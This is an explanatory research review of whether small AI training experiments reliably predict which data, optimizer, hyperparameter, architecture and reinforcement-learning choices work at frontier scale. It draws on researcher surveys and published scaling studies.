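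Respondents rated how important different resources had been to the success of the project that they felt had contributed most to their field in the previous five years. Ninety per cent rated specialised knowledge, talent or skills as very or extremely important, compared with 52% for large amounts of compute and 51% for unique data. If their current budget doubled, 52% said they would first hire researchers, programmers or engineers, about a fifth would first buy compute, and about a fifth would first collect or clean data.

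In the previous two years, 76% of respondents had at least sometimes revised a project because they didn't have enough compute, but 43% had never rejected one for that reason. This may be because researchers often respond to a shortage by running a smaller version of the project, though Gelles and colleagues don't report what people changed. One respondent chose projects that didn't need much compute and said there were several lifetimes' worth of them. Another wrote that "there's a ton of research that could be done on much smaller scales." A third complained that reviewers often reject papers for having too few experiments when the researchers lacked the compute to run more.

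This is weaker support for small experiments than it appears, because most of the respondents, unlike the staff of a frontier company, had no experience of the large experiments whose value is in dispute. Two-thirds worked in academia. The survey asked how many GPU-hours people had used on their most compute-intensive project of the previous five years, and so few were at the top of the range that the researchers merged the two highest groups into one starting at just over 50,000 GPU-hours. By comparison, the medium run on the example ladder takes 67,000 GPU-hours, which is a thousandth of the frontier run's compute.

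Respondents who used more compute were also more worried about not having enough, and the academics who used the most were the most worried. Gelles and colleagues suggest that people may sort themselves into these groups by the research they want to do. Researchers who enjoy theory or small models have little use for a large cluster, while those who want to study large models need one. The survey shows that people who chose research that suited the compute they had were mostly able to do it, but it provides little evidence about whether they would have made the same choices with a frontier company's chips.

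An academic project can succeed by establishing something true about a 100-million-parameter model, but a frontier company also needs to know whether the finding will improve a model a thousand times larger. An experiment big enough for a good paper may therefore be too small to justify changing the company's training recipe.

Gelles and colleagues, who ran the survey, wrote that a lack of compute was holding back progress toward more general models, but that this affected a small minority of AI researchers. Micah Musser, who led the original report, argued in The Hill that policy should suit the whole field and not just "a few important but anomalous language models," but those are the models that matter for questions about frontier training.

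The respondents also expected compute to become less important. While 59% strongly agreed that it had driven AI progress over the previous decade, only 40% strongly agreed that it would do so over the next one. The share who strongly agreed rose from 31% to 53% for better algorithms. This view resembles Ilya Sutskever's later argument that ideas have become the scarce input, but most of the respondents worked outside the companies that were about to scale up.

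### Surveys from 2026

There appears to be no 2026 survey of company staff about the scale of their experiments. The surveys published so far are mostly about how much AI tools help people with their work. From February to April, METR (2026) surveyed 349 technical workers, including 71 researchers and 87 software engineers. The median respondent reported working three times as fast with AI. METR also asked respondents in several ways how much more valuable their work had become, and the median answers ranged from 1.4 to 2 times.

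Anthropic has surveyed its own staff on similar questions, polling fewer than 20 people for each of two earlier models and 130 for Mythos Preview. METR (2026) later put the self-reported productivity gain from Mythos Preview at around fourfold, but it urges a great deal of caution about the productivity figures. In another of Anthropic's surveys, 4 of 18 respondents thought the model could replace an entry-level researcher after three months of work on the software around it.

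The Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research* reports on a survey from November and December 2025. Its highlights cover coding benchmarks, hiring, company valuations and data centres, but not experiment size.

This is a missed opportunity, because AI tools have begun to create a mild version of the scenario that Forethought's interviewees could only imagine in 2024. If Anthropic's researchers really can do several times as much work as before, and their share of the chips hasn't grown as quickly, they should be able to say whether their experiments now take longer to start and whether they have made them smaller in response.

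### How much weight the answers can bear

Together, the three interview studies reached at most 38 people, about half of whom worked or had worked at a leading company. None of the samples was random. Forethought found all five of its interviewees through professional contacts, and believes their views best represent researchers who expect fairly quick progress over the next decade. Owen also used contacts and referrals, as did Field's team, although Field's team made a point of looking for people who disagreed. The large surveys had low response rates. Fewer than 2% of the roughly 31,000 people on CSET's contact lists responded, as did about 2% of those METR emailed.

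Forethought's interviewer promised not to ask for specifics about anyone's current work. This protected the interviewees but left out the details that would have made their answers most useful. For example, a researcher who had recently seen a promising change fail in a large run could say only that such failures happen. This may be why the examples of methods that fail at small scale, GANs and RLHF, were already familiar from published research.

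People are also poor judges of their own productivity. In an early-2025 experiment by METR, participants overestimated the time AI saved them by an average of 40 percentage points. Forethought's interviewees had a harder task, because they were estimating the effect of a hypothetical change at a hypothetical company, while METR's participants were judging work they had just finished.

Employers also have an interest in the answer. A company raising money for data centres benefits if people believe that more compute brings progress, while the belief that ideas matter more helps a company with fewer chips than its rivals. Anonymity gives staff less reason to repeat the company line, but working there still influences their views. Some people Field's team interviewed said that frontier companies have an incentive to exaggerate because they answer to investors, and that strong believers in AI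 progress are more likely to join them. Field also classified the interviews' themes without a second reader to check the counts, and used an AI system to sort participants' positions for the charts.

Toner and colleagues consider researchers' impressions useful, though sometimes misleading, and would like companies to disclose how they divide their research spending. Chan, Padarath and colleagues (2026) propose a similar measure in *Measuring AI R&D Automation*, the share of research spending that goes to capital rather than labour. Neither figure would directly show how well results from small models carry over to large ones. To show that, a company would have to report how many changes passed its small tests and how many of those still helped at each larger size. Any company that uses a scaling ladder should already have most of the data.

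## Published tests of whether small pretraining results hold at scale

Academic and open-source groups have published some of the figures that companies keep private. They try the same set of training options on small and larger models, then count how often the option that worked best on the small models also worked best on the larger ones. These tests mostly cover pretraining. Reinforcement learning raises separate questions about scale.

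A fair test needs large training runs of the losing recipes as well as the winner. If a company trains one large model with its preferred recipe and the model turns out well, nobody learns whether a rejected recipe would have done better.

### Choosing the data

*DataDecide* (Magnusson, Tai and colleagues, 2025) tested whether small models can predict which pretraining datasets work best for larger ones. The team used 25 datasets, some well-known web collections and others variants with different filtering, mixing or deduplication. On each dataset they trained models of 14 sizes, from 4 million to 1 billion parameters, with 100 tokens per parameter and three random seeds. The resulting 1,050 models took about 820,000 GPU-hours to train. The team ranked the datasets by the billion-parameter models' scores on ten multiple-choice benchmarks, then checked how well the smaller models had predicted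 that ranking.

Results from models with 150 million parameters correctly predicted which of two datasets would produce the better billion-parameter model about 80% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. Each small run used only about 2% of the compute of a billion-parameter run, because it used less data as well as a smaller model.

Twenty-five datasets form 300 pairs, so 80% accuracy means about 60 wrong choices. Many of those were probably between datasets that performed almost equally well. For some datasets, scores on most tasks had a standard deviation between seeds of up to two percentage points, even at a billion parameters. Picking the slightly worse of two nearly equal datasets does little harm, but a team that makes ten independent choices at 80% accuracy gets all ten right only about 11% of the time.

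The team tried eight ways of using scaling laws to extrapolate from several model sizes, and none predicted better than ranking the datasets at a single size with the same compute. This is surprising because the datasets' curves often crossed, which a ranking at one size can't predict. Extrapolation probably added about as much error as it removed.

*Can Small Training Runs Reliably Guide Data Curation?* (2025) reports, from more than 20,000 training runs, that the learning rate used for small models also affects how well they rank datasets. At ordinary learning rates they ranked datasets poorly, and a team that took only its top few choices to a large run could end up with a loss more than 0.25 higher than the best dataset would have given. At learning rates below 0.0001, the small models' rankings agreed closely with the large models', with a correlation above 0.92 for all three architectures.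 A rate that low would usually be a poor choice for getting the best performance from the small model itself.

The better of two data choices can change with a small increase in model size. In *Selecting Repetition Counts Across Model Scales in Data-Constrained Pretraining* (2026), a 35-million-parameter model did better after 36 passes through a Wikipedia-derived dataset than after 24, while an 80-million-parameter model did better after 24, by 0.139 nats (the usual unit of loss). Larger models probably memorise repeated text sooner. Using the same number of repeats across sizes, as Reflection does, keeps comparisons fair, but a company can't assume that the best number for a small model is also best for a large one.

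*Small-Scale Experiments* recommends its method only for changes to the model, with the data held fixed. Two models trained on the same data tend to have the same abilities if they reach the same loss, even if their architectures differ. This no longer holds when the training data differs, as in Hugging Face's comparison of Wikipedia with web pages. Magnusson's team avoided the problem by comparing benchmark results instead of loss.

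### Choosing the optimizer

Most companies have long trained language models with an optimizer called AdamW, which adjusts the size of each parameter's update separately. Newer optimizers such as Muon, SOAP and Shampoo treat a layer's parameters as a matrix and adjust them together. Their inventors and early users reported that these optimizers trained models 1.4 to 2 times as fast as AdamW.

*Fantastic Pretraining Optimizers and Where to Find Them* (Wen, Hall and colleagues, 2025) compared AdamW with ten alternatives on models of 130 million to 1.2 billion parameters. The models trained on one to eight times the "Chinchilla" amount of data, about 20 tokens per parameter, which a 2022 study had found to be the best use of a fixed training compute budget. To match the loss of the best alternative at each size, AdamW would have needed 1.4 times as many tokens for the smallest models but only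 1.1 times as many for the largest.

The fitted curves also predicted that Muon would do slightly worse than AdamW at 7 billion parameters with the Chinchilla amount of data. Muon would then be a change that helps small models and hurts larger ones, but the team did not train 7-billion-parameter models to check. At 1.2 billion parameters, Muon's remaining advantage in loss already did not lead to better benchmark scores. With the most data, AdamW averaged 67.15% and Muon 66.98%.

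Wen's team traced much of the speedup originally claimed for new optimizers to poor tuning of AdamW. Many earlier comparisons had copied AdamW's settings from the GPT-3 recipe, and changing only the learning rate made a 100-million-parameter model train up to twice as fast. A new optimizer could therefore seem to double training speed without being any better than a well-tuned AdamW.

In *Hyperparameter Transfer Enables Consistent Gains of Matrix-Preconditioned Optimizers Across Scales* (2025), Qiu, Chen and colleagues suspected that poor tuning could also explain why the gains shrank. Researchers can try hundreds of settings on a small model but only a few on a large one, so a new optimizer may run with unsuitable settings on the large one. Qiu's team tuned each optimizer on a 190-million-parameter model, then used mathematical rules to adjust the learning rate and the weight decay (a steady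 pull on the parameters toward zero) as the models got wider.

With these rules, Muon, SOAP and Shampoo kept a speedup of about 1.4 times from 190 million to 1.4 billion parameters. When the team left the settings unchanged as the models grew, the speedup quickly vanished. Under a simpler rule that suits AdamW, Muon's speedup was less than 1.1 times at 1.4 billion parameters, close to what Wen's team had found. Doubling or halving the learning rate and weight decay on the larger models did not improve the results.

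The two groups used the same model shapes and nearly the same range of sizes, yet saw different trends. Wen's team fitted curves to predict how the best settings vary with model size and data, then tested them with a full search at 1.2 billion parameters. The predicted settings came within 0.003 of the best loss. But that search was for AdamW, so Muon could still have been at a disadvantage. Qiu's team also used smaller batches, meaning its models processed less text before each update. It expected this to make the new optimizers look worse, so batch size probably doesn't explain why they did better in its tests.

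Moonshot AI trained Kimi K2, a trillion-parameter model, using a variant of Muon. This shows that the optimizer can work at that size, but without a matching model trained with AdamW, it doesn't show how much compute Moonshot saved.

The disagreement makes reports like Sholto Douglas's, that some changes help small models and hurt large ones, harder to interpret. A change can fail on a large model because the idea doesn't scale or because nobody has worked out how its settings should scale. If the settings are the problem, finding the right rule for scaling them would let a company recover the gain without a larger experiment.

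Researchers can also make the wrong choice if they judge a run too early. Companies usually lower the learning rate toward the end of training, and Wen's team saw the ranking of optimizers change during that phase, sometimes more than once. Similarly, in *ArchSpace* (2026), models with lower learning rates were ahead in the middle of training, but a model with a higher rate had the lowest loss at the end. Very short trials, like those of Karpathy's agent, carry the same risk.

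### Copying settings from small models

Many of the rules for adjusting settings come from *Tensor Programs V*, which Greg Yang and colleagues published in 2022. They proposed μP (maximal update parametrization) so that researchers could find good settings on a small model and use them on a much larger one.

μP adjusts for width, the number of values each layer handles per token. In a layer twice as wide, each output adds up twice as many inputs. A training step moves the weights on those inputs in a coordinated direction, so the same learning rate changes the output about twice as much. With Adam, the optimizer that AdamW extends, μP halves the layer's learning rate each time the width doubles. Each step then changes the layer's output by about the same amount at any width.

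Qiu and colleagues tested transformers from 128 to 4,096 units wide. For every optimizer they tried, using μP to transfer the learning rate from narrow to wide models gave the wide models a lower loss than copying the rate unchanged. But μP's mathematics describes extremely wide networks, and with some of the newer optimizers the best learning rate still changed with width at realistic sizes. Explicitly setting the size of each update largely fixed this. The team still advises more careful study when the large model is over ten times as wide as the small one and gets proportionally more data, because an earlier, larger study found that μP set Adam's learning rate too high in that case.

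μP also needs help in longer runs. *How to Set the Learning Rate for Large-Scale Pre-training?* (2026) cites research showing that the method helps mainly in the early stages of training, and that researchers have to adjust weight decay to extend the benefit. *Weight Decay may matter more than muP for Learning Rate Transfer* (2025) explains why. In the usual version of AdamW, the strength of weight decay is multiplied by the learning rate, so lowering the rate for a wider model also weakens the decay. Keeping the two independent made learning rates carry over well to a billion-parameter model trained on 20 billion tokens. Qiu's team also separated them, but got its best results by making the decay weaker in proportion to width, so the exact rule is unsettled.

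*Scale Weight Decay and Train Better* (2026) combines μP with the rule that the best learning rate is inversely proportional to the cube root of the number of training steps, so a run eight times as long would use half the learning rate. With both rules, the researchers could set the learning rate for any model width and run length without further tuning.

Settings copied from a small model can work well on a larger one even if they aren't exactly optimal. In *Understanding the Mechanisms of Fast Hyperparameter Transfer* (2025), the best learning rate for the Muon optimizer changed as GPT-2 models became wider, but the loss varied so little around the best rate that the copied rate was almost as good.

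Large models generally tolerate imperfect settings better than small ones. *Small-Scale Experiments* measured this by training models with randomly chosen settings. At 4 million parameters, 7.9% of the settings came within 0.1 bits per character of the best loss, compared with 28.1% at 134 million.

When the team tried only 4 or 16 settings per model size, they could not see a reliable scaling law. The law was clearly visible with 64 settings and accurate with 256. Few researchers search that thoroughly, which helps explain why so many distrust very small models. The search takes little compute at the smallest size, where all 256 runs of a 4-million-parameter model together use about 0.4% of the compute of a single billion-parameter run. These results fit well with Ryan Greenblatt's claim that large experiments partly make up for careless setup.

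### Reproducing training instabilities

In 2023 Mitchell Wortsman and colleagues found that small models trained at a high enough learning rate develop two of the instabilities that had disrupted large training runs. In one, the scores that attention uses to weigh earlier tokens grow until the model attends almost entirely to a few tokens. In the other, the raw scores behind the model's predictions drift to extreme values. The remedies that teams had used on large models also worked on the small ones. The researchers could sometimes predict an instability by tracking how certain internal values grew with model size.

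The researchers knew which instabilities to look for because they had already appeared in large runs. Their work shows that small models can reproduce a known problem, which is easier than discovering an unknown one.

### Predicting task scores

Companies care about what a model can do, which is harder to predict than its loss. *Scaling Laws Are Unreliable for Downstream Tasks* (2025) re-examined data from earlier studies and found that most task scores did not follow a predictable scaling law. Some scores rose and then fell, some showed no trend, and others jumped suddenly. A task that scaled smoothly in one experiment sometimes didn't in another. *Small-Scale Experiments* reports that as few as 39% of tasks scale reliably.

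Part of the trouble comes from how researchers score the answers. Suppose a small model gives the right answer to a question a probability of 5% and one of the wrong answers 40%. If better data triples the right answer's probability to 15%, the model still chooses the wrong answer, so its accuracy stays the same.

Magnusson and colleagues therefore tried ranking small models by the probability each assigned to the correct answer. On HumanEval and MBPP, two coding benchmarks, this raised the share of correct choices between datasets from about chance to 80%. On these and three other benchmarks, the rankings were right more than 80% of the time about which dataset would give better accuracy at a billion parameters. This took 0.01% of the target model's compute, about enough to train a 10-million-parameter model in full. On two maths benchmarks, the rankings stayed close to chance.

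Accurate loss predictions don't always identify the best training recipe. *ArchSpace* used scaling laws to predict the loss of billion-parameter models trained on about 130 tokens per parameter. At that model size, the longest run behind the predictions used only about 10 tokens per parameter. The predictions were off by an average of just 1%, but every recipe in the comparison finished within 1% of the lowest loss, and the one with the lowest loss did not have the best task score. The researchers used both loss and task scores to choose their recipes.

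### How much progress depends on scale

The largest dispute has been over architecture. It began in 2024, when Ho and colleagues estimated that better algorithms had cut the compute needed to train a language model to a given level of performance by a factor of about 22,000 between 2012 and 2023.

In *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025) investigated where that gain came from. They took a small modern transformer, reversed individual improvements, and measured how much more compute it needed. Most improvements reduced the compute needed by a factor of less than two. All of the tested changes together, including the switch from an older architecture called the LSTM, made training 7.9 times as efficient. Multiplying the separate gains would have given 21.7, so improvements interfered with each other here too. Adding published estimates for mixtures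 of experts, better data and better ways of splitting text into tokens brought the total to about 76 times.

To explain the remaining gap, the team compared how the architectures scale, training LSTMs with up to 20.5 million parameters and transformers with up to 29 million. An LSTM processes text one token at a time and keeps a running summary, whereas a transformer can use earlier tokens directly. The transformer's advantage grew with scale. The LSTM needed 7.9 times as much compute as the transformer to reach a fairly high loss, and 29 times as much to reach a lower one.

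The team then extended the curves to 1.3 × 10^22 FLOP, its figure for a leading model's training compute in 2023:

| Source of the gain | Efficiency multiplier at 2023 compute |
|---|---|
| Replacing LSTMs with transformers | 352 |
| Dividing compute better between parameters and data | 3.7 |
| Improvements that help about equally at every scale | 2.6 |
| All together | about 3,360 |

The first two gains depend on scale. They make up 88% of the total when measured logarithmically, so that every tenfold improvement counts equally. At 10^16 FLOP, algorithmic progress may have been only about 20-fold.

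If this is right, developers with a lot of compute have gained far more from new algorithms than those with little, and the growth of compute explains much of what looks like steady progress in algorithms. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) works through an extreme version, in which better algorithms raise a model's abilities only up to a limit set by training compute. In that case, automated researchers might discover much better algorithms but have to wait for more compute before those algorithms produced better models.

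The direction of the result is more certain than the 352-fold figure, which depends on a very long extrapolation. If the largest transformer in the experiments got about 20 tokens per parameter, its training took 10^17 FLOP, and the 2023 compute figure is about 130,000 times larger. *Small-Scale Experiments* found that scaling laws from tiny models held up over roughly a tenfold increase in model size, but predictions further out varied greatly between samples of runs. Much of that variation came from the estimate of the final error E, which Gundlach's team set to the same value for both architectures. The team found that the two scale-dependent changes still made up most of the gain if the difference between the slopes was 25% larger or smaller.

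The measured speed of progress also depends on the baseline. Gundlach and colleagues give the example of a series of ever-larger mixture-of-experts models. Their efficiency appears to grow by 63% a year when compared with LSTMs, simply because the models are getting larger, but it stays at twice that of ordinary transformers.

### Discoveries that began small

Critics of an earlier version of the scale argument replied that its main examples all began in tiny experiments. The transformer, the mixture of experts and multi-query attention each appeared in papers whose experiments used around 10^19 FLOP, about a sixth of the compute used in the hour-long test on the example ladder. The critics suspect that the inventors first noticed the benefits in even smaller runs, but they accept that today's versions probably benefited from larger experiments.

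Multi-query attention is hard to classify. In this design, all of a layer's attention heads share one set of stored information. It did clearly worse in Hugging Face's small test, and researchers who measured only loss in a small experiment would have rejected it. Its benefit comes when people use the finished model, because a layer with 32 heads stores only a thirty-second as much. That reduction matters more for large models and long texts, but an engineer can calculate it without training a large model.

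Both sides can be right about the transformer. Researchers could see on very small models that it was better than an LSTM, and its advantage became much larger as compute grew. The experiments by Gundlach's team support both points, since the team trained only models with 29 million parameters or fewer and still saw the advantage grow from 7.9 times to 29 times. For a company, the size of a gain on a small model matters less than whether a scaling ladder can show if the gain grows or shrinks with scale.

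Those experiments came years after the transformer had succeeded, so the researchers knew which architectures to compare and what to look for. The critics' three examples are all large advances that succeeded, which is also the weakness of Sutskever's list of breakthroughs. Gundlach's team says there may be undiscovered algorithms that make small models worse but would help larger ones, like change Y in the crossing example.

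Research on dividing compute between parameters and data is a better example of a misleading ladder. In 2020, Kaplan and colleagues at OpenAI used scaling laws to conclude that model size should increase much faster than data as compute grew. In 2022, Hoffmann and colleagues at DeepMind found that the two should grow at the same rate. By then, companies had trained several large models on too little text. According to Gundlach's analysis, the two rules performed similarly within the range that Kaplan's team had tested but diverged beyond it.

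Later researchers traced the mistake mainly to method, so it is weaker evidence for large runs than it looks. The smallest models distorted the results because of how Kaplan's team counted parameters and how slowly it raised the learning rate at the start of training. The team also didn't tune its settings separately for each model size. Better small experiments might have given the right answer, but nobody noticed the problem until another team redid the work. By then, the error had become more expensive because companies were training larger models.

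### Whether a ladder shows the trend

Newer experiments show that a gain can last as scale increases or change in several ways. The gain lasted in *Loop the Loopies!* (2026), which tests an architecture that reuses some of its layers, so the model does more processing without storing more parameters. The team built four pairs of models of increasing size, with equal compute in each pair, and the looped model did better in every pair.

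*Small Initialization Matters for Large Language Models* (2026) describes a gain that shrank in a larger model but was later recovered. Starting training with smaller random parameters lowered the loss by about 0.05 in a model with 100 million parameters, but by only 0.003 in one with 1.5 billion. A company would normally drop an idea at that point, but the researchers looked for the cause and found two other effects that were cancelling the benefit. One came from normalization, a step that rescales the values passing between layers. It includes a tiny constant to avoid dividing by zero, and the constant dominated when the values became very small. The other was attention's tendency to concentrate on the first token. The gain returned once the researchers had dealt with both. Tests at increasing model sizes correctly showed that the idea didn't work in its original form, but not that it could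 be fixed.

*Small-Scale Experiments* used small models to revisit a decision that had taken the field nearly three years to make. The original transformer applied normalization after each block, and later models apply it before. The team trained hundreds of models with 4 million and 34 million parameters, using different settings, and checked its conclusions on models with 134 million. The experiments together took about as much compute as four or five runs of a billion-parameter model.

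Normalizing first gave better results across the tested sizes and was much easier to tune. But when the researchers fitted curves that let each design have its own final error, the curves predicted that the older design would eventually perform better at larger scales. The researchers had good reason to distrust that prediction, because small runs provide little information about the final error and they already knew which design had worked better in practice. A team facing a new question would have to decide whether to trust such a prediction without that knowledge.

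The largest of these tests found a gain that an ordinary scaling ladder could easily have missed. *Physics of Language Models* (Allen-Zhu, 2026) studied *Canon layers*, which mix each token's internal values with those of the three tokens before it and add less than 0.2% to a model's parameters. In models with 1.3 billion parameters trained on 100 billion tokens, a typical size for academic work, random variation between runs mostly hid the benefit. The benefit was already clear in models with fewer than 100 million parameters on artificial tasks designed to test particular skills, such as finding a fact that takes several steps to reach.

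Allen-Zhu then trained 64 models with 1.3 to 8 billion parameters on 1 to 2 trillion tokens. Training each of the largest took around 40,000 GPU-hours and cost roughly $100,000. At every size, the worst transformer with Canon layers had a higher average score than the best one without them. At 8 billion parameters, models with the layers needed about 30% fewer training tokens to reach a given score on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, and this saving did not appear to shrink as models grew.

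Results on the artificial tasks had also correctly predicted that a simple, low-compute alternative to standard attention would match a more elaborate one once both had Canon layers. Each run on these tasks used 100 to 1,000 times less compute than the large tests. A well-designed small experiment can therefore be more informative than an ordinary one with far more compute, though its designers have to know which skills to test. Allen-Zhu designed both the tasks and the layers, so the evidence is weaker than if another group had made the predictions. Two much larger open models have since adopted similar layers, but without a controlled comparison at that size.

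The same runs showed that choosing an architecture by its benchmark average can miss a serious weakness, even at 8 billion parameters. Some models with more efficient forms of attention matched or beat ordinary transformers on the average of 13 benchmarks but could not reliably find a person's birth year in a 500-token text.

### How far the open tests reach

All of these experiments stop far below frontier scale. Allen-Zhu's largest models took about 5 × 10^22 FLOP, roughly the medium run on the example ladder and less than a thousandth of its frontier run. The billion-parameter models in *DataDecide* used about 7 × 10^20, less than an 80,000th of the frontier run. The forecast in the *Beam Model Technical Report* reached about a twentieth of the frontier run's compute, but it was for a single recipe, and Reflection did not train the rejected recipes at full size for comparison. Public evidence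 therefore covers the lower rungs of the ladder fairly well, but includes almost nothing on how often experiments on the upper rungs lead researchers to choose the wrong recipe.

| Decision | Smallest scale that has predicted it | Known failures | Strength of evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Which dataset to use | 150 million parameters, for about 80% of choices at 1 billion; about 10 million on some benchmarks | Close choices, crossing curves, maths tasks, how often to repeat data | Strong up to 1 billion parameters; no open test of this kind above that |
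| Which optimizer to use | 190 million parameters, for a speedup that lasted to 1.4 billion | Speedup fell from 1.4 to 1.1 times in another study; poorly tuned baselines; judging runs too early | Mixed, because two careful studies disagree |
| Learning rate and related settings | Models 128 units wide, for models up to 4,096 wide | Long runs, unsuitable weight decay, drift with some new optimizers | Good for width, weaker for very long runs |
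| How to prevent instability | Small models at high learning rates | Instabilities that nobody has yet seen in a large run | Good for two known problems, little for new ones |
| Which recipe will score best on a task | About 10 million parameters, for choosing data on five benchmarks | Sudden jumps, scores with no trend, lowest loss and best score in different recipes | Weak in general; better for tasks that researchers have checked |
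| Which architecture to use | 4 to 34 million parameters for where to normalize; under 100 million for Canon layers | Gains hidden by noise, gains that shrink, unreliable long extrapolations | Moderate up to 8 billion parameters, but often with the answer already known |

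## Whether reinforcement learning research needs larger runs

In pretraining, a model gets a correction for every token. Even if it gave the right token a probability of only 1%, the optimizer can raise that probability. In reinforcement learning, a model usually gets one score for a whole attempt, which may run to thousands of tokens. If every attempt fails, there is no successful attempt to reinforce. A reinforcement learning experiment can therefore need a capable starting model even when the experiment itself uses little compute.

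### When successes are rare

In GRPO, a common RL method for reasoning, the model attempts each problem several times. The optimizer then makes the attempts that scored above the group's average more likely and the others less likely. If every attempt fails, none scores above the average, so the model learns nothing from that group.

Suppose a small model solves a task once in 10,000 attempts and a large one once in 10. With 16 attempts per group, about 81% of the large model's groups contain a success, compared with 0.16% of the small model's. In a batch of 48 such problems, the large model would get about 39 useful groups, while the small one would average one every 13 batches.

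If the large model has 100 times as many active parameters as the small one and writes answers of the same length, each attempt takes 100 times the compute. But it needs only a thousandth as many attempts, so each success takes a tenth of the compute. The small model would use less compute per success only if the large one had more than a thousand times as many active parameters.

Most of the compute goes into pretraining the large model. The 10-billion-parameter model on the example ladder took 6 × 10^23 FLOP to pretrain. Generating an attempt takes about two operations per parameter for each token, and learning from it takes about six more. A million attempts of 10,000 tokens each would use 8 × 10^20 FLOP, or about 1/750 of the pretraining compute.

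Researchers can also make success less rare by choosing easier tasks or showing the model some solutions first. *CoScale-RL* (2026) describes a method that collects worked solutions to problems the model can't solve, trains the model on them, and applies RL to a problem only when the model can sometimes solve it.

### Models that were too small

While developing R1, DeepSeek first tried RL on a 7-billion-parameter model and a 16-billion-parameter mixture of experts, according to *DeepSeek-R1* (2025). Neither improved meaningfully on AIME, a mathematics contest for US high-school students, and both tended to repeat themselves as their answers grew longer. RL produced large gains only when the team moved to models with 32, 230 and 671 billion parameters.

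In the same paper, Qwen2-Math-7B, a 7-billion-parameter model specialised in mathematics, did improve. It scored 22.3% on the 2024 AIME after about 10,000 RL updates, compared with 7.9% for the standard instruction-trained version. Improvement probably depends on how often a model succeeds at the task, and making the model larger is only one way to raise that rate. Qwen2-Math-7B came out in August 2024, before o1, so it had not learned from a reasoning model's outputs. This supports Ryan Greenblatt's belief that researchers could have shown the method working on fairly small models.

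*100 Days After DeepSeek-R1* (2025), a survey of attempts to reproduce R1, lists successful reinforcement learning on models with 1.5 to 32 billion parameters. But DeepSeek had distilled the 1.5-billion-parameter model from R1, so that experiment also depended on a very large model.

The method probably doesn't work on models below some minimum level of ability. Noam Brown, who works on reasoning at OpenAI, told Latent Space in *Scaling Test Time Compute to Multi-Agent Civilizations* that a model needs a certain basic ability before extra thinking helps. The Japanese blog post *OpenAIを揺るがしたreasoningモデル開発の裏側* quotes him as saying that reasoning models could have arrived earlier than they did, but that the approach would not have achieved much with GPT-2. One of Forethought's interviewees had made a similar point about human-feedback training.

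Above that minimum, results from smaller models can still guide the training of larger ones. DeepSeek says that promising RL results on a 30-billion-parameter model gave it the confidence to train R1 at 660 billion.

### Settling the method before spending

By May 2025, Sholto Douglas was working on scaling up RL at Anthropic. He told Patel in *Is RL + LLMs enough for AGI?* that RL had finally worked for language models, though he thought the evidence was conclusive only in mathematics and competitive programming. He said a model has to succeed sometimes to learn. Programs that learn chess or Go are never without successes to learn from, because one player always wins. Language models can usually solve some basic tasks after pretraining, so they skip the long initial period without improvement that was typical of RL experiments around 2017.

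Patel asked why companies spent hundreds of millions of dollars on a base model but only about $1 million on RL, a figure he recalled from a blog post by Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei. Douglas compared RL to a space mission that can leave later with a faster ship. A company wants to be sure it has the right algorithm before it spends heavily. If $5 million of experiments doubled the method's efficiency, for example, a planned $100 million run would cost $50 million. He added that everyone was by then scaling up RL, so he didn't expect the low spending to last.

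A year earlier, he had told Patel that a company must keep doing big runs to avoid pursuing an approach that doesn't scale. The two recommendations are compatible because RL runs are more flexible than pretraining runs. Before pretraining starts, a team normally fixes the model's size, the amount of data and the schedule for lowering the learning rate. Douglas said that a team whose pretraining run has gone wrong by the halfway point has "really messed it up".

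RL starts from a finished model and can add abilities in stages. A team can stop to test or release the result, then continue with more compute or harder tasks. Douglas's example was OpenAI's o3, which used ten times as much compute as o1. With steps of that size, a team can test the method at each stage with a tenth of the compute that the next stage will use.

### Why GPT-5 may have used less compute than GPT-4.5

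Epoch AI's *Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5* (2025) suggests that a shortage of compute for experiments can affect which model a company releases. The exact figures for both models are uncertain, but Epoch AI thinks GPT-5's final training very likely took less compute than GPT-4.5's.

Until about September 2024, most language models used around 100 times as much compute for pretraining as for post-training. New reasoning methods then made tripling post-training compute at least as useful as tripling pretraining compute. Epoch AI roughly estimates that these methods let a company reach the same performance with a tenth of the pretraining compute. In its example, a company could spend $20 million on pretraining and $2 million on post-training to match a model that had cost $200 million to pretrain and $2 million to post-train.

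This explains how OpenAI could beat GPT-4.5 with less compute, but not why it didn't apply the new methods to a model of GPT-4.5's size. Epoch AI believes doing so would have taken too much time or too much experiment compute. Each RL test runs the model through its tasks, which takes longer and uses more compute on a larger model. OpenAI also needed more high-quality training tasks, and Anthropic's models were beating OpenAI's at coding.

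Much of this is inference. Epoch AI infers that GPT-5 probably took more compute to develop than GPT-4.5 once experiments are included. It bases this on projections by The Information, a news outlet, that OpenAI's spending on research and development compute would rise from about $5 billion in 2024 to $9 billion in 2025. Epoch AI has no direct evidence of why OpenAI chose the smaller model, and there are other plausible reasons. A smaller model costs less to serve, and Josh You, an analyst at Epoch AI, told Transformer in *Where have the really big AI models gone?* that he believes OpenAI considered GPT-4.5 worse at coding than Anthropic's smaller Claude 3.6 Sonnet.

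### Predicting the rest of an RL run

The largest open study of how RL scales is by Khatri, Madaan and colleagues (2025), in *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs*. They used more than 400,000 GPU-hours, mostly to train an 8-billion-parameter model on maths problems whose answers a program could check. Every 100 steps they measured its pass rate, the share of attempts that succeeded, on 1,000 problems they had kept out of training. They then fitted this curve:

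pass rate = R0 + (A − R0) / (1 + (C_mid / C)^B)

R0 is the pass rate before RL, C is the RL compute so far, and A is the ceiling the pass rate approaches as compute grows. C_mid is the compute at which the model has made half of its eventual gain, and B sets how steeply the curve rises. The curve rises slowly at first, speeds up and then levels off, whereas a scaling law for pretraining describes an error that falls toward a floor.

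A recipe can therefore be faster but have a lower ceiling. Suppose two recipes both start from a 20% pass rate. The fast one has a ceiling of 52%, with C_mid at 1,000 GPU-hours and B at 1.5. The slow one has a ceiling of 61%, with C_mid at 3,000 and B at 1.

| RL compute (GPU-hours) | Fast recipe | Slow recipe |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 36% | 30% |
| 4,000 | 48% | 43% |
| 16,000 | 52% | 55% |
| 100,000 | 52% | 60% |

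The slow recipe takes the lead at about 9,000 GPU-hours, so a team that stopped both runs at 4,000 and compared only their scores would choose the wrong recipe. Khatri's team saw such reversals in practice. For example, small batches did better than large ones early on but worse as compute grew. A team can avoid this mistake by comparing the fitted ceilings as well as the scores.

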